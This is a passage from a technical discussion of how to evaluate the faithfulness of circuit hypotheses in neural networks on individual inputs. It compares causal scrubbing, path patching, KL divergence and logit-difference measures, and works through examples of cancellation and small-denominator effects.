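Path patching offers a way around the negative denominator. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues start from a single pair, a reference input $x$ and a source input $x'$, and measure the unexplained effect

$$\delta\big(G(x),\, G_H(x, x')\big)$$

where $\delta$ is their dissimilarity measure. In the strictest sense, a hypothesis is true only if this effect is zero for every pair. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this too demanding for modern networks and average over pairs instead. They note that the average can be small even if the effect is very large on some inputs, and suggest looking at the maximum where rare failures matter.

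If the tester keeps $x$ fixed and averages only over source inputs, the same construction gives a percentage for one input:

$$P(x) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\delta(G(x), G_H(x, x'))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\delta(G(x), G(x'))\big]}\right) \times 100\%$$

A dissimilarity is never negative, so the denominator is never negative and $P(x)$ cannot exceed 100%. It can still fall below 0% if the patched outputs are further from the model's output on $x$ than its outputs on the source inputs are. The score is also still unstable when the model gives nearly the same output on $x$ as on the whole pool, but the pool then contains little for the hypothesis to explain.

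A large denominator can make even a poor hypothesis score close to 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that this happens when $\delta$ is the absolute difference in loss and the network is usually correct with high confidence. For example, if swapping the whole input raises the loss on $x$ by 12 and the patched network's loss is 1.2 higher than the intact one's, the score is 90%. But if the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, as is usual, an increase of 1.2 cuts that probability to about 30% of its former value. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing instead by the loss of a uniform guess, or of a guess based on class frequencies. On a single input these losses can be small too, which brings back the problem of a small denominator.

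Whether positive and negative errors cancel depends on where the absolute value goes. For one input, write $L(x,s)$ for the loss in one run. There are three natural summaries:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\,|L(x,s) - L_{\text{model}}(x)|, \qquad |\mu(x) - L_{\text{model}}(x)|, \qquad \mu(x) - L_{\text{model}}(x)$$

Suppose the intact network has a loss of 1.0 on an input, and the altered network has a loss of 0.4 in half the runs and 1.6 in the other half. The standard score used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averages the absolute differences in loss, which gives 0.6. Their variant for comparing expected losses over a dataset takes the absolute value after averaging, which gives 0. Their path patching attribution averages the signed differences, which also gives 0. The attribution score can therefore be zero for an input even when the loss changed in every run.

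Squaring has a similar effect. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness for each example as $|s_M - s_C|^k$, where $s_M$ and $s_C$ are the scores of the model and the circuit and $k$ is 1 or 2, and only then averages over examples. With random source inputs, a circuit has many scores on the same example. If the tester squares the error in each run before averaging, then

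$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(L(x,s) - L_{\text{model}}(x))^2\big] = \big(\mu(x) - L_{\text{model}}(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_s[L(x,s)]$$

so the score includes the spread between resamples as well as the average error.

Taking an absolute value or square inside the average is reasonable for path patching. If the hypothesis is exactly right, the output stays the same in every run, so any spread counts against it. In fixed-reference scrubbing, however, the altered network processes other members of the class instead of $x$. The intact model's loss varies between those members, so the scrubbed losses would vary even under a correct hypothesis, and the absolute value or square would penalise that variation.

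### Other measures for one input

A tester can also report a distance between the intact and altered outputs instead of the percentage. The table compares five such measures for a single run.

| Measure | What it needs | Range | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed loss difference | The correct label | From minus the intact loss upwards, with no upper limit | Changes among the wrong answers |
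| Absolute change in logit difference | Two answers to compare | 0 upwards, no limit | Changes to all other answers |
| Absolute change in probability difference | Two answers, or two sets of answers | 0 to 2 | Large changes in logits when the model is nearly certain |
| KL divergence from the model's own output | No label | 0 upwards, no limit | Whether a change matters for the behaviour under study |
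| Change of top answer | No label, but a list of possible answers | 0 or 1 | Changes in confidence |

The loss difference is easy to interpret when the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability: an increase of 0.69 means the probability has halved. The loss difference doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among wrong answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, since the hypothesis then need not include paths that only move probability between wrong answers. But on a single input, the loss difference can hide a complete change in what the model predicts. At the second "Newport" in the news text about the two festivals, the intact model predicts "Folk" and the actual word is "Jazz". If an altered network predicted "Blues" but gave "Jazz" the same probability as before, the loss difference would be zero.

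The logit difference suits a hypothesis about a choice between two answers, such as "Mary" and "John". It doesn't account for other words, so an altered network that keeps the logit difference between the two names but gives a third word a higher logit than either would get a perfect score. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that the measure extends poorly to tasks with several correct answers, because logits are not normalised and researchers cannot simply add them up. They can add up probabilities instead. For a prompt that calls for any year later than a given one, they compare the total probability of the correct years with that of the incorrect years.

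KL divergence compares complete probability distributions. If the intact model gives answer $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the altered network gives it $q_k$, then

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. As *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes, it is never negative, whereas a change in logit difference can be positive or negative. The researchers also found that their automated circuit search performed worse when it used logit difference. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend average KL divergence because errors on different examples can't cancel.

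Large values of KL divergence are hard to interpret when the model is almost certain of its answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the intact model gives one of them a probability of 0.999. If the altered network gives that answer a probability of 0.001, the divergence is 6.9. If the probability is 0.000001, the divergence is 13.8, twice as large, although the answer is very unlikely in both cases. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a related problem in a study of whether models' written reasoning affects their answers. After reinforcement learning had made a model's answers nearly deterministic, a KL-based measure rose and fell erratically with the remaining uncertainty. The researchers suspected that large values partly reflected the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions, and used a gradient-based measure instead. Wu and colleagues also had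 numerical problems with KL divergence and used probability differences.

The top answer is the simplest thing to compare. Zhang and colleagues check whether the circuit and the model choose the same answer from a list of candidates, correct or not. This check revealed a weakness in the 26-head circuit that its average score did not show. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong.

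However, a tiny change can flip the model's top answer if its logit is only slightly higher than the next one. Zhang and colleagues examined this by matching correct and incorrect answers on the gap between the two highest logits, called the margin. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers. It reproduced 46.7% of the correct answers with margins like those of the errors, and 54.9% of the errors. Much of the apparent difference between correct answers and errors in this case came from the size of the margins. A changed top answer on one input is therefore stronger evidence against a hypothesis when the intact model's margin was large.

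None of these measures is reliable on its own. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference to rank the same pairs of circuits, with the same prompts and swaps. All three ranked some pairs in the wrong order, judged against a separate measure of behaviour. KL divergence with resample ablation misordered 18.0% of the pairs of candidate circuits from ordinary pretrained models. These results are over datasets, so they do not give an error rate for a single input, but they are a reason to report more than one measure.

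### When the input has no label

Researchers usually develop a hypothesis on labeled data, but a prompt from deployment often has no label. Without one, the tester can't calculate the loss on $x$, the scrubbed loss or the baseline, and has only the model's own output to work with.

Measuring loss against the model's own output is useful even when a label is available, because the tester wants to explain the answer the model gave, which may differ from the label. Suppose the model answers incorrectly, with a loss of 3.0 against the label, and the altered network answers correctly, with a loss of 0.1. The loss has improved by 2.9, but the circuit does not explain the model's behaviour because the altered network has not reproduced it.

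A commenter on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* asked why testers compare the altered and original networks through their separate losses. A reader of Redwood Research's work raised the same point with an example. Suppose a network has learned to compute $\sin(x)$, and every label in the test data is 0. An altered network that computes $\cos(x)$ has the same average squared error, so the hypothesis recovers all of the loss even though the altered network computes a different function. The same problem occurs on a single input. With a label of 0, outputs of 0.6 and −0.6 both have a squared error of 0.36, but comparing the outputs directly gives a difference of 1.2.

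Redwood Research replied that a tester who wants to explain the function itself can choose a measure such as the distance from $\sin(x)$. It cautioned that matching outputs do not prove that a hypothesis is complete. If a network computes $\sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x)$, a circuit with only the first term matches its output but omits the other two terms. Redwood Research also cautioned that comparing full outputs brings back the noise it had wanted to leave out by explaining an average.

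The caution about noise matters most for fixed-reference scrubbing. Two balanced strings have the same expected scrubbed loss, but the intact model may be 99.9% sure of one and 95% sure of the other. Comparing the scrubbed outputs with the intact model's output on each string distinguishes them, but part of the resulting distance is ordinary variation between balanced strings. The tester can estimate that part by measuring the distance between the intact model's output on $x$ and its outputs on other inputs that match $x$ on the claimed features. If the hypothesis is correct, the scrubbed outputs' distance should be close to this estimate rather than to zero.

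The label can also be the model's top answer on $x$. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe this convention for explanations of which parts of an input mattered. The evaluator records the class the model predicts for $x$ and tracks that class's score as the input changes. For a circuit, the loss then measures how much of the model's support for its own answer remains after the swaps. This is nearly equal to the KL divergence if the model is almost certain of its answer, because the term for that answer dominates the sum, but if the model is unsure, KL divergence also reflects changes in the other answers.

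### A recommendation

The following proposal is based on these arguments and is not an established protocol. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation must determine which measure of faithfulness to use. When the question is whether a known circuit produced the model's answer on $x$, the main measure should compare the altered network's output with the model's own.

With path patching, a reasonable metric is the KL divergence from the intact output to the patched one, calculated for each run and then averaged. The tester should report this average alongside the divergence from swapping the whole input. "0.3 out of 4.1" is more informative than "93%", and it lets a reader see whether the second number is too small to support a percentage. If the hypothesis concerns only a choice between two answers, the absolute change in their logit difference fits the claim better.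 With causal scrubbing, the tester should also report the variation between matching inputs, for the reason given above.

The share of runs in which the top answer stays the same is also worth reporting, along with the model's margin on $x$. This share is easy to understand, and it shows when the answer changes despite a small divergence. If $x$ has a label, the signed loss difference shows whether the swaps made the network better or worse at the task, but it should not be used alone to judge whether the circuit explains the answer.

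$R(x)$ is useful mainly for comparing a new input with older results that used loss recovered. Anyone who reports it should also state the three losses, and should leave out the percentage if the intact model does no better than the baseline. To combine several inputs, the tester should average the numerators and denominators separately, then divide.

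## What the average over inputs hides, and the case for using it anyway

A hypothesis can recover all of a model's average loss even though the swaps it permits change the loss on every input, because decreases on some inputs offset increases on others. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* calls this cancellation.

The argument for scoring inputs individually runs as follows:

1. A correct hypothesis permits only swaps that leave the model's behaviour intact, whatever the input.
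2. The standard test compares the model's average loss with the average scrubbed loss.
3. These two averages can be equal even if the swaps change the loss on every input.
4. A false hypothesis can therefore pass the standard test, and the losses on individual inputs can reveal the error.

The standard test compares expected losses over a dataset, and *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) still describes it that way. Simple examples show that the averages can agree while the losses on individual inputs differ. The disagreement is over whether a correct hypothesis must hold on every input or only predict the average.

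### Cancellation in two small examples

The first example in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* uses the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, all equally common. The label is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The model returns the first bit, so it is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11.

A false hypothesis claims that the model returns the second bit. Under this hypothesis, a source input only has to match the second bit of the reference input. Its first bit, which is the one the model really returns, is 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half. The scrubbed model is therefore wrong half the time on every input:

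| Input | Label | Model's output | Model's loss | Mean scrubbed loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With 10,000 resamples, the researchers got a scrubbed loss of 0.51 and attributed the difference from 0.5 to sampling noise. They count this as 100% loss recovered. That percentage is strictly undefined, because shuffling the labels also gives a loss of 0.5, which makes the denominator zero. The per-input score $R(x)$ is still defined. Each input has a baseline and a scrubbed loss of 0.5, so the hypothesis scores 0% on all four.

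In the second example, the model does better than chance. The input is a list of numbers. The last is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the others are digits from 0 to 9. The label is the sum of the list. The model returns the sum plus 2, so its absolute error is 2 on every input. A false hypothesis claims that the last number is irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it with a random choice of −1 or 1.

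Suppose the last number is 1. Half the runs replace it with another 1, and the error stays at 2. The other half replace it with −1, which lowers the output by 2 and happens to correct the model's mistake, so the mean scrubbed loss is 1. If the last number is −1, the error stays at 2 in half the runs and grows to 4 in the half that replace it with 1, so the mean is 3. The average over the whole dataset is still 2, and the experiment confirmed this.

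Shuffled labels gave a loss of 6.0 here, so the hypothesis recovers exactly 100% of the loss by the usual formula. For an input whose own baseline loss is also 6, $R(x)$ would be 125% if the list ends in 1 and 75% if it ends in −1.

The researchers advise testers to check the loss recovered on individual samples instead of relying on averages, and report that Redwood Research had also started to look at individual losses. They make no claim about how often such cases occur in trained networks, but *AtP* (2024) reports that the effects of a language model's components often cancel across prompts.

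Signed differences cancel when the tester averages them over inputs, just as they do over resamples, so absolute or squared differences are safer. The mean absolute change per input is 0.5 in the XOR example and 1 in the offset example.

### How much an average can hide

Both false hypotheses pass only because the model makes mistakes. An absolute error cannot fall below zero, so a swap can lower the loss only on inputs where the model has some loss to begin with. If the average stays the same, the decreases and increases must be equal in total, and the decreases cannot add up to more than the model's own loss. For any loss that is never negative, it follows that

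$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\mu(x) - L_{\text{model}}(x)\big| \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,[L_{\text{model}}(x)] \qquad \text{if the two averages are equal}$$

The limit is 1 in the XOR example and 4 in the offset example, so the actual changes of 0.5 and 1 are well within it. For a model that makes no mistakes, the limit is zero, so an unchanged average means an unchanged loss on every input.

This helps explain why the average worked well in another experiment in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*. The model in that experiment added four digits in a fixed order and made no errors. The researchers tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order the model might have used. The correct hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the loss rose as the hypotheses got more of the intermediate steps wrong.

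Language models are not in this position on ordinary text. Nobody can predict every next word, so even a very good model has enough loss for cancellation to occur. The researchers also recommend particular caution with models that generalise poorly.

### A false hypothesis that beats the model

Swaps can also improve the average. Redwood Research gives an example in which each input is a number and one of two equally common game modes, EASY or HARD. The task is to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that looks random to anyone who cannot compute it. The model may answer "0", "1" or "I don't know".

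In EASY mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, while in HARD mode a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" always scores 0. A model that cannot compute hashes should guess in EASY mode and say "I don't know" in HARD mode, because on average guessing earns 0.5 points in EASY mode and loses 5 in HARD mode.

Now suppose the hypothesis is that the model outputs its usual guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. Scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same output under this hypothesis. If the reference input is a HARD one with the correct answer 1, half the source inputs are other HARD inputs, on which the model outputs "I don't know". The other half are EASY inputs on which the model guesses 1. The scrubbed model therefore gives the right answer in half the runs, even though the model itself doesn't compute that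 answer, because the source inputs were chosen using it.

On an EASY input, half the source inputs are HARD ones, so half the model's guesses turn into "I don't know". The scoring rule then gives these averages:

| Input | Share of inputs | Model's score | Mean scrubbed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARD | 50% | 0 | 5 |
| EASY, model guesses right | 25% | 2 | 1 |
| EASY, model guesses wrong | 25% | −1 | −0.5 |
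| Average | | 0.25 | 2.625 |

The scrubbed model scores more than ten times as high as the real one. The hypothesis would pass a test that only requires the scrubbed model to do no worse, but would fail one that requires the two averages to be close. The second test can still accept a false hypothesis, because one false claim may raise the score while another lowers it, which can bring the average back to the model's own.

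### Why the causal scrubbing authors still prefer averages

Redwood Research explains averages over inputs to leave out noise. Its example is an untrained network with random weights. The network does nothing interesting, so the natural hypothesis is that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs. This hypothesis predicts the average loss well, because shuffling outputs that already have nothing to do with the labels changes little. But it fails on individual inputs, where a hypothesis would have to reproduce the arbitrary calculation behind each output.

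Trained networks can contain something similar when one neuron represents several features, which researchers call polysemanticity. The features then interfere with each other. Redwood Research analyses a model with two variables and one neuron, and a simplified version with numbers shows what happens to the losses. Suppose the task is to output $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, but the model computes

$$(x_1 + x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2$$

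The last term is the interference. The two variables are independent, and each is 0 half the time and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability. On the quarter of inputs where both are nonzero, the interference is 2 or −2, so the squared error is 4. The error is 0 on all other inputs, so the model's average loss is 1.

Redwood Research would explain this model by treating the two squared terms as important and making no claim about the interference. Scrubbing then keeps the squared terms and takes the interference from another input chosen at random. Whatever the reference input, the loss is 4 in a quarter of the runs and 0 in the rest, so every input has a mean scrubbed loss of 1. This equals the model's average loss exactly, but it doesn't match the model's loss on any individual input. Scrubbing lowers the loss from 4 to 1 on a quarter of the inputs and raises it from 0 to 1 on the rest.

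Redwood Research considers this result a success. The model represents both variables in one neuron without correcting the random errors this causes, and the hypothesis describes exactly that. The match is also some evidence that the model does nothing more complicated. If another part of the model compensated for the interference, random errors from other inputs would not match the compensation, and the average loss would change.

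The same example shows how the average can mislead. Suppose the tester splits the interference into two halves, $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2$, and draws each from a different input. The independent errors partly offset each other, so the average loss drops to 0.5 and the scrubbed model looks better than the real one. Redwood Research warns about this effect, which comes from ignoring the correlation between the two halves.

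In both the interference example and the XOR example, scrubbing gives every input the average loss. But the XOR hypothesis is wrong about which bit the model uses, while the interference hypothesis is right about both variables and just doesn't cover the rest. A tester who looks only at the losses, averaged or individual, therefore can't tell the wrong hypothesis from the incomplete one.

Commenters on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* disagreed about whether a measure should penalise an explanation for leaving out random interference. One argued that it should not, because understanding the interference would not help anyone predict whether a mechanism will work on new data. The same would apply to a heuristic that fires on some inputs without affecting average performance. Another replied that if someone claims a component computes $f$ and it computes $f$ plus a little of something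 else, the claim is wrong and the measure should show it. A heuristic that makes no net difference on one dataset may also be crucial on another, and a leftover memorised circuit that does no harm on the original data could ruin performance elsewhere.

Both arguments concern new data, but they suit different questions. Random errors are a distraction when the question is why a model performs well on average. But when the concern is one unusual input from deployment, a part of the network that made no net difference on earlier inputs may have produced the output, and a test that ignores that part would miss the cause.

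*interpretability science*, a blog post on hypothesis testing for neural networks, proposes a way to test a hypothesis without explaining the noise. The tester adds up the squared changes in loss over all inputs, does the same for many alternative hypotheses, and compares the original's score with theirs. Noise that no hypothesis captures should worsen every score, so a good hypothesis can still do better than the alternatives. But the result depends on which alternatives the tester includes, and the post treats that choice as part of the test.

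### Looking for swaps that move the average

Redwood Research has also proposed a check that keeps the average but makes cancellation harder to exploit. An adversary adds details to the hypothesis, which reduces the swaps the test permits, and the tester checks whether the average changes considerably. In the guessing game, the adversary could add that the mode matters. The test would then swap inputs only within the same mode, EASY or HARD, and the average score would fall from 2.625 to the model's true 0.25.

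The check also works on the XOR example. The adversary can add that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. The inputs 01 and 11 then keep their own outputs and their loss of 1, while 00 and 10 still have a scrubbed loss of 0.5. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which exposes the false hypothesis.

But no added detail can expose the false hypothesis about the offset. The error in each run is 2 plus the new last number minus the old one, and this error is never negative. Over the whole dataset, scrubbing draws the new last numbers in the same proportions as the old ones, so their averages are equal and the mean error is always 2. Similarly, the interference hypothesis passes because its loss depends only on the interference term, whose values scrubbing also draws in their usual proportions. In these examples, both the hypothesis that Redwood Research considers good and a false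 one pass the check.

A stricter option is to choose the most harmful permitted swap for each input. This raises the average loss from 0.5 to 1 in the XOR example and from 2 to 3 in the example with the offset, so the tester would reject both hypotheses. It also raises the loss from 1 to 4 in the interference example, and the tester would reject that hypothesis too. One researcher who worked on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* also expected the worst case to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

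### What a mismatch on one input shows

In the same discussion, one of the causal scrubbing authors regretted presenting the method as a test of hypotheses. They now prefer to say that it computes a strong prediction of a hypothesis, which is that making all the permitted swaps will not change the average output. A false hypothesis can make a true prediction, so a matching average does not prove the hypothesis right. If a hypothesis predicts only the average, a difference between the scrubbed loss and the model's loss on one input does not refute it.

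A mismatch on $x$ that random resampling cannot explain is therefore evidence only that the hypothesis does not account for the model's output on $x$. The hypothesis may still correctly explain the model's average performance. To show that it doesn't, the tester needs evidence beyond this input, such as an added detail that changes the average.

The interference example shows why the limited conclusion can still matter. If both variables are 1, the correct answer is 2, but the model outputs 4. Its loss is 4, and the mean scrubbed loss is 1. The hypothesis fully explains why the model's average loss is 1, but it leaves out the interference term that caused the error on this input.

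## How much measured circuit scores differ between inputs

In small constructed examples, the average score can be good even when the loss changes on every input. Circuit scores for trained language models also differ widely between inputs. Researchers disagree about how much of this variation comes from faults in the circuits and how much comes from the way the scores are defined.

### A good average with a wide spread

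Miller and colleagues described the problem in 2024, using the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to complete a sentence about two people with the name that has appeared only once. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be completed with "Mary".

Miller and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging each position over prompts that mention three different names. The circuit's discoverers had used a similar test and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's average logit difference between the two names. But scores on single prompts ranged from below 0% to far above 100%, with a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not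 on many individual prompts.

Scores were systematically higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("John and Mary went...") than when it came second, so reporting the two word orders separately would remove part of the variation.

Miller and colleagues argue that an ideal circuit's scores should vary little between inputs, and that if they vary a lot, the choice of components has at least partly balanced very high scores against very low ones. This argument is weaker for the most extreme outliers. The original 87% is a ratio of means, so a prompt on which the model barely prefers either name adds only the circuit's logit difference to the total, however high its percentage score. Other prompts therefore don't need low scores to offset a score of 20,000% on such a prompt.

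### Real mismatch or small denominator

A score of 20,000% may mean that the circuit behaved strangely, or only that the model gave the two names almost equal probabilities, which makes the denominator tiny.

Wu and colleagues attribute most of the extreme scores to small denominators. Much of their evidence comes from subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. One type of prompt starts with a plural noun that requires a plural verb, as in "The teachers from the schools". The matched prompt replaces "teachers" with "teacher". The output measure is the total probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.

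The scores may vary because a circuit chosen for its average performance fits some prompts better than others. To rule this out, the researchers searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, always with a target of 826 connections. Unfaithfulness ($U$), the distance of the score from a perfect 1, still varied greatly, from low values for most prompts to about 20 for one prompt, sample 78.

The researchers then removed the denominator. They measured the gap between the circuit's output and the model's on the same prompt:

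$$\text{gap} = |Q_{\text{model}} - Q_{\text{circuit}}| = U \times |Q_{\text{model}}|$$

$Q_{\text{model}}$ is the change in the model's output measure between the two prompts. The researchers found that the prompts with the smallest $|Q_{\text{model}}|$ tended to have the highest unfaithfulness but the smallest gaps. If extreme values of $U$ came from badly wrong circuits, the gaps on those prompts should have been large too.

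The gap is thus the measurement that separates the two explanations, and it has to be checked for each prompt. Unfaithfulness for sample 78 rose to about 80 at another circuit size. Each output measure is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the gap cannot exceed 2. It follows that

$$|Q_{\text{model}}| = \frac{\text{gap}}{U} \le \frac{2}{80} = 0.025$$

Changing the prompt therefore moved the model's own output measure by at most 2.5 percentage points, but this bound doesn't show that the gap was small. If the model's change was 0.001, the gap was a minor 0.08, but if it was 0.01, the gap was 0.8, a serious mismatch. The correlation makes a small gap more likely on prompts like this one, but doesn't establish its size on any particular prompt.

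A small gap is also weak evidence for a circuit when the model's own change is small, because an empty circuit would have a small gap too. An empty circuit leaves every activation at its value on the partner prompt, so its gap equals $|Q_{\text{model}}|$. If the model's change on a prompt is 0.01, the empty circuit's gap is only 0.01.

### Why weak behaviour needs more connections

Wu and colleagues also explain why circuits of the same size do worse on prompts where the model's output changes little. Their search scores each connection by its contribution to the change, and these contributions add up to $Q_{\text{model}}$. Across prompts, a larger change came mostly from larger contributions by the most important connections, while the many minor connections contributed about the same amount. They call this pattern selective contribution scaling.

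Suppose that the important connections contribute 0.50 on one prompt and 0.05 on another, while the minor ones contribute 0.10 on both. A circuit with only the important connections has the same gap of 0.10 on each prompt. But it misses 17% of the model's change on the first prompt and 67% on the second:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.50 + 0.10} \approx 0.17, \qquad \frac{0.10}{0.05 + 0.10} \approx 0.67$$

Unfaithfulness can rise far above 1 if the contributions have opposite signs. If the important connections contribute 0.10 and the minor ones −0.09, the model's total change is 0.01. The circuit's change is ten times as large, so its unfaithfulness is 9.

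Under this explanation, the two readings differ less than the word "artefact" suggests. In both examples, the circuit omits connections that affect the model's output on that prompt. Their effect is small in absolute terms but large relative to that output. These connections can be ignored when explaining why GPT-2 usually picks the right verb, but they are the reason it was undecided on the prompt in the last example.

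The researchers checked these correlations on agreement, IOI and a task about choosing a later year, using the small language models GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The general pattern held, but many of the correlations were not statistically significant, often because nearly all the prompts had low unfaithfulness. One type of agreement prompt had only 11 examples. On the year task, the gap first rose and then fell as the model's change grew, and the researchers left out the upper 30% of the range before calculating that correlation. They note that prompts with small changes still generally did not have large gaps.

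The results from Wu and colleagues suggest that small denominators probably caused the outliers that Miller and colleagues reported. They are weaker evidence about the middle half of the scores, because a few near-zero denominators cannot spread half of all prompts over 50 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also tested circuits from their own search, not the 26-head circuit. To settle whether small denominators explain the variation in that circuit's scores, a tester would plot the gap in logits on each prompt against the model's own logit difference.

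Miller and colleagues tested a four-layer model's circuit for filling in parameter names in the documentation of Python functions. The probability that the circuit gave to the correct name also varied widely between prompts. Small denominators can't explain this variation, because the score is a plain probability. But the full model's probability may vary between prompts too, so the result doesn't prove that the circuit and the model differ. Again, the informative quantity is the difference between them on each prompt.

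### One input's score as the circuit grows

Adding connections to a circuit can make it match the model much less closely on a single input. For sample 78, Wu and colleagues found an unfaithfulness of 0.267 with just 31 connections, but it rose to around 80 in larger circuits. They used the same pair of prompts throughout, so random source inputs did not cause the change.

The researchers explain this by comparing the circuit and the model as functions over many inputs. Two very different functions can have the same value at one point. A small circuit may therefore match the model on $x$ by accident and lose that match as it grows, even while it becomes more similar to the model on other inputs. Averages over many prompts are more reliable because accidental matches are unlikely on all of them. In these experiments, the averages improved more steadily with circuit size.

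A good score on one input is weaker evidence than the same score on a dataset. Wu and colleagues suggest a more cautious score called pessimistic unfaithfulness, which is the worst value found as the circuit grows from its current size towards the full network. A single size that happens to score well doesn't lower it, and it never rises as connections are added. But it requires a series of circuits, which an automated search produces but a handwritten hypothesis usually doesn't provide. A tester with a single hypothesis could instead score it on several close variants of $x$.

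### Inputs that use different circuits

Some mismatches arise because the model handles different inputs in different ways, not because of small denominators. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts and compared the circuits. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none between groups.

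They also tried using one prompt's circuit on another. The table gives the probability of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one:

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

On the second prompt, the borrowed circuit favours the wrong verb form. The gap is 0.34, compared with 0.05 for the prompt's own circuit, so the failure is visible without normalising the gap. The two circuits share only about 13% of the connections that appear in either. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often.

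A score averaged over a dataset may not reveal that the dataset mixes inputs of this kind. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing tasks on purpose. One task was addition. The other, entity binding, gives a list of objects in labelled boxes and asks what a particular box contains. They searched Llama-3.1 8B for circuits with 5% of the model's connections, using 600 prompts for each search. They then tested each circuit on 200 new prompts per task, with activations from a corrupted prompt outside the circuit. As before, 0 corresponds to an empty circuit and 1 to the full model:

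| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for it. It seems to combine two mechanisms, since 28% of its connections appear in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. The effect is common, but with a cruder method for ranking connections, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

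A circuit's score can also differ between inputs within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in an IOI sentence or the position of the box that a question is about. They tested circuits from one variant on another in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the last box.

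To count as a failure, a drop had to exceed a noise floor. The researchers estimated this floor by drawing two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's 200 test prompts and comparing the circuit's scores on them. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6. One variant had a floor of about 122 points because the empty circuit scored almost the same as the full model, so the researchers excluded that variant.

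Given these results, a low score on a new input may mean that the input belongs to a group the model handles differently, even though the hypothesis is right for most of the original data. Rai and colleagues tried to find such groups automatically by clustering prompts according to which connections mattered most on each. For GPT-2 small, on a mixture of IOI and a task about continuing repeated sequences, this produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The sequence circuits scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits did the same on sequence prompts. Circuits from random groups showed no such division.

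The method was less reliable within a task. Of the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, clustering gave clearly separate circuits for four, and random grouping showed a boundary for two. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The paper also does not settle how to assign a new prompt to a group, which a tester with one deployment input would need to do.

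### Whether the same parts matter on every input

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits instead of their scores. It covers six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers ranked the model's parts by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. They then measured what share of the parts in a typical prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of the task's circuits.

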